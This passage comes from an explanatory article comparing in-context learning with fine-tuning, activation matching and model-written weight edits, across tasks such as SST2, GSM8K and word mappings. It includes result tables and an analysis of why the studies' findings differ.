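Matching closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting, even though its targets came from the model's own prompted answers rather than the correct ones. Matching alone didn't improve calibration here, but fine-tuning afterwards raised accuracy above the prompt's and cut calibration error to less than half of the prompt's. Llama-3.2-1B gained even more with eight examples. Its accuracy was 53.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 77.0% in context, and 90.4% with matching followed by fine-tuning.

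On other tasks, the gains with four examples ranged from large to negligible:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | In context | Fine-tuning | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 63.6% | 67.4% | 78.7% |
| Science questions with arbitrary labels | 87.7% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 30.0% | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| True-or-false questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
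| School math problems (GSM8K) | 76.4% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 55.3% |

AGNews has four classes, so guessing would get about 25%, and none of the methods did much better. When the model trained on AGNews classified BBC articles, matching activations before fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 31.8% to 27.9%. With eight examples, Llama-3.2-1B also did better on AGNews with ordinary fine-tuning (38.2%) than with matching first (35.8%). In these cases the prompt taught the model little, so the activations it produced were poor targets.

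On StrategyQA and both kinds of math problem, matching closed part of the gap but still scored lower than the prompt. On GSM8K, the shortfall shrank from 6.6 percentage points with two examples to 1.2 with eight. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the small LoRA adapters can't hold the effect of longer prompts. They also point out that Qwen's earlier training included a lot of science and math, which may make it unusually good at learning such tasks in context.

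Matching can also transfer a prompt's faults. In one test, the demonstrations were science questions with four answer options, but the new questions had eight. In-context accuracy fell as the number of demonstrations grew, and so did the accuracy of models trained only by matching. Models trained by matching and then on the correct answers avoided the decline.

### Whether the activations are what matters

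Since matching activations is a kind of distillation, the benefit could come from copying the prompted model in general rather than its activations in particular. Mishra and colleagues tested this by training Llama models on the prompted model's full output probabilities, without using its activations. Every trained model in this comparison learned from the prompted model's answers, with no access to the correct ones.

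| Training signal | GSM8K, four examples | SST2, eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model's answers | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Prompted model's output probabilities | 36.1% | 55.9% |
| Activations, then answers | 30.3% | 64.7% |
| Activations and answers together | 37.0% | 66.9% |
| None (examples in the prompt) | 34.6% | 77.0% |

On GSM8K, training on output probabilities worked about as well as the best method that used activations. A long written answer gives the model a probability distribution to copy at every token, so the outputs alone contain a lot of information. A one-token answer contains much less, which may be why activations had the advantage on SST2. But the SST2 results for activation training had standard deviations of 18 to 19 percentage points, so this comparison is weak.

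Mishra and colleagues also compared the LoRA weights. They extracted the main directions from each adapter and computed an overlap that is 1 if two adapters use the same directions and 0 if their directions are all at right angles. Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning had almost no overlap with the others. Adapters from matching followed by fine-tuning shared about 39% of their space with those from matching alone. Mishra and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning practically can't reach the weights that matching finds.

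That conclusion is too strong. The second stage begins from the matched weights, so some overlap is inevitable. Wang and colleagues also found that two training runs on the same data can produce quite different vectors. The overlap between two ordinary fine-tuning runs would be a useful control. The accuracy results are better evidence that matching supplies something a few labels don't.

In Llama-3.2-1B with eight SST2 examples, matching and then fine-tuning reached only 65.7% when the adapters changed W_Q and W_K alone, but about 90% when they could also change W_O or W_V. W_Q and W_K only determine where the heads attend, and a prompt without demonstrations gives them little to attend to, so the weights probably also have to change what the heads output.

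### Writing the change without training

Another way to find a fixed change is to have a more capable model write it. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) used four large commercial models as "editors", including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each editor worked in a Python session that contained the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers. The editor got 16 examples of a task and the exact format of the test prompts, and could run the small model up to 50 times. It could overwrite any weight but couldn't compute gradients.

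The six tasks mapped a word or number to another: antonyms, capitals, past tenses, French translations, doubling a number and adding 7 to it. Without examples, the small model scored 0.3%, usually because it copied its input. Skianis and Likas compared the editors with prompting and with several kinds of training on the same 16 examples:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|
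| Examples in the prompt | 89.3% | None |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.5% | Nearly all |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 4.5% |
| Rank-one update to one MLP matrix, trained by gradient descent | 88.2% | 0.9% |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | Nearly all |
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 (completed runs) | 88.5% | 0.002% |
| Task vector written into one MLP unit by a script | 59.2% | Under 0.001% |
| Fixed rank-one update based on the identity | 12.8% | 1.8% |

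The trained rank-one update did about as well as a prompt, so a fixed rank-one change can be enough for these tasks. The update calculated from the identity worked less well, reaching 59% on capitals but failing on most of the other tasks. Its formula changes only the input side of the MLP in one chosen layer, while the exact version also changes a bias, covers every layer and depends on the query. Skianis and Likas adjusted only the layer and the strength, and they caution that a better implementation might do more.

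The editors' results also need some qualification. The figure for Fable 5.1 excludes 2 of its 18 runs, which didn't finish, and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy falls from 90.4% to 80.5% if its unfinished runs are counted. The editors had also already learned the tasks, and they often generated extra examples, some of which were in the hidden test set. When they could use only the 16 examples, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.0%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 85.8%, stayed close to the trained models.

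### A task vector with a switch

Skianis and Likas found the same construction in the weights in 32 of the 87 completed edits to this model. The editor measured the average shift v that the examples caused at the answer position, then made an MLP unit add v whenever the prompt had the right format. It detected the format with a vector k whose dot product with the activation x was about 1 at the end of a test prompt and about 0 elsewhere.

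Each unit in this kind of MLP multiplies two numbers it computes from x, one of which first passes through a function called SiLU (z/(1 + exp(−z)), which is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large z). The unit then adds an output vector multiplied by the result. The editor set both sets of input weights to αk and the output vector to v/(α·SiLU(α)). If s = k·x, the unit adds

v × s·SiLU(αs)/SiLU(α)

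With α = 5, it adds all of v at s = 1, 23% of v at s = 0.5, and less than 1% at s = 0.1. This solves the rank-one identity's problem with multiple queries. The vector k serves as w, a direction with about the same dot product for every query in the task's format. The switch also protects the model's predictions on other text. When a script added the vector everywhere, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, nearly tripled, but with the switch it didn't change.

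The switch responds to the format more than to the task. In the 23 edits that acted through such units, Skianis and Likas found that the median activation of the largest units was 6.1 for the task they were written for, 4.0 for the other five tasks and zero for ordinary text. A model edited to give antonyms may therefore be pushed towards antonyms even when a prompt in the same format asks for something else.

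One vector also isn't enough for every task. The script's single unit reached 90% on capitals and 84% on antonyms, but only 38% on translation and near zero on arithmetic. The editors did much better on the last two because they could try another construction when one failed.

Simple edits can sometimes reproduce more than a word-mapping rule. In a separate experiment, edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model made it reason through GSM8K problems without an instruction to do so. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 59.1%, about the same as with a step-by-step instruction in the prompt but below the 67.4% reached with 16 worked examples. One of the edits was a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix, and the shift it caused had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the shift caused by the instruction.

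### How close the trained models came to the prompt

Skianis and Likas also compared the shifts that prompting and training cause in the residual stream at the answer position. After the last layer, the shifts in the four kinds of trained model had average cosines of 0.72 to 0.82 with the shift from prompting. For a random edit of the same size, the cosine averaged 0.04 over the layers the edit reached.

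These values are much higher than the roughly 0.2 in the debate over hidden gradient steps, but they don't show that the models worked the same way. The small model started by copying its input, and both methods made it give the right answer instead. After the last layer, only the conversion to token scores remains, so two changes that replace the same wrong word with the same right one should look similar there.

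The outputs support this interpretation. The trained models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of test items. But when the prompted model was wrong, they repeated its wrong answer only 13% to 18% of the time, so most of the agreement came from both models being right. A model can also be accurate with very different activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, an editor's updates for the two arithmetic tasks reached 100% accuracy, even though their cosines to the shift from the examples were only 0.01 and 0.00.

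### When the prompt's wording changes

The original test prompts put "Input:" before each word and "Output:" before the answer. When Skianis and Likas switched to a question-and-answer wording, in-context learning kept an accuracy of 89%. The trained rank-one update fell to 48%, Opus 5.5's edits to 31% and Fable 5.1's edits to 13%.

The switch explains why the edits are fragile. If rewording the prompt lowers s from 1 to 0.5, the unit adds less than a quarter of the task vector. The trained update has no explicit switch, but gradient descent also fitted it to prompts in one format and did not optimize it for others.

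When GPT-6 Astra was told that its edits would be tested on four wordings, and was shown all four, the edits' average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, compared with 88% for in-context learning. Accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit became about 16 times as large. On five other wordings that the model hadn't seen, its edits scored 20.9%, compared with 17% to 30% for fine-tuned models and 79.9% for in-context learning.

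In that last test, the demonstrations used the same new wording as the query, so they showed the model the new format along with the task. A fixed weight change can't get that information from the query. The comparison reflects how people use prompts, but it doesn't show that in-context learning would handle an unfamiliar format better than the weight change if its demonstrations used the old format.

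It isn't known whether matching activations would make a weight change more robust to wording. Mishra and colleagues tested new kinds of text but kept the same template. For instance, after training on four film reviews from SST2, Qwen3-4B classified the sentiment of financial news with 82.4% accuracy if it had first been trained to match activations, and 68.4% otherwise. With the film reviews in its prompt instead, its accuracy was 41.9%, so in-context learning can also depend on demonstrations that resemble the query.

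### Why fine-tuning looks worse in one study

Mishra and colleagues found ordinary fine-tuning far behind a prompt and unlike it inside, while Skianis and Likas found it almost as accurate and close to the prompt at the last layer. Both can be right, because the studies differ in nearly every respect that affects the comparison:

| | Mishra and colleagues | Skianis and Likas |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | SST2, with labels 0 and 1 | Six word and number mappings |
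| Training examples | 4 | 16 |
| Further examples for tuning | 2, to decide when to stop | 30, to choose the training settings |
| Activations | Attention outputs | Shifts in the residual stream |
| Similarity to the prompted model | Lowest in the middle layers | 0.72–0.82 after the last layer |

A model can't reliably learn which digit means positive from four sentiment labels, as the standard deviation of almost 11 percentage points suggests. Sixteen country-capital pairs identify the relation almost completely, and the model can then use what it learned in pretraining. The 30 extra examples also made it easier to find settings that work.

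A result from the second study supports this explanation. Skianis and Likas tested SST2 on Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 examples and the words "positive" and "negative" as labels. In-context learning reached 96.0%, LoRA 89.7% and the trained rank-one update 93.1%. Both trained methods still trailed in-context learning, but by 3 to 6 percentage points rather than 20. The model, the labels and the number of examples all changed, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered most.

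The similarity results don't conflict either, since attention outputs can differ while the residual streams match. Suppose that in the prompted model, attention adds (1, 0) to the residual stream and the MLP adds (0, 1), while in the fine-tuned model they do the reverse. The attention outputs then have a cosine similarity of 0, but both models add a total of (1, 1). Mishra and colleagues also found more similarity near the last layer than in the middle, as one would expect if the two methods reach the same answer through different computations.

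The accuracy gap between prompting and ordinary training also limits how much distillation can gain. On the word mappings, ordinary training came within about 3 percentage points of the prompt's accuracy, so context distillation could add little. On SST2 with four examples, the gap was 20 points.
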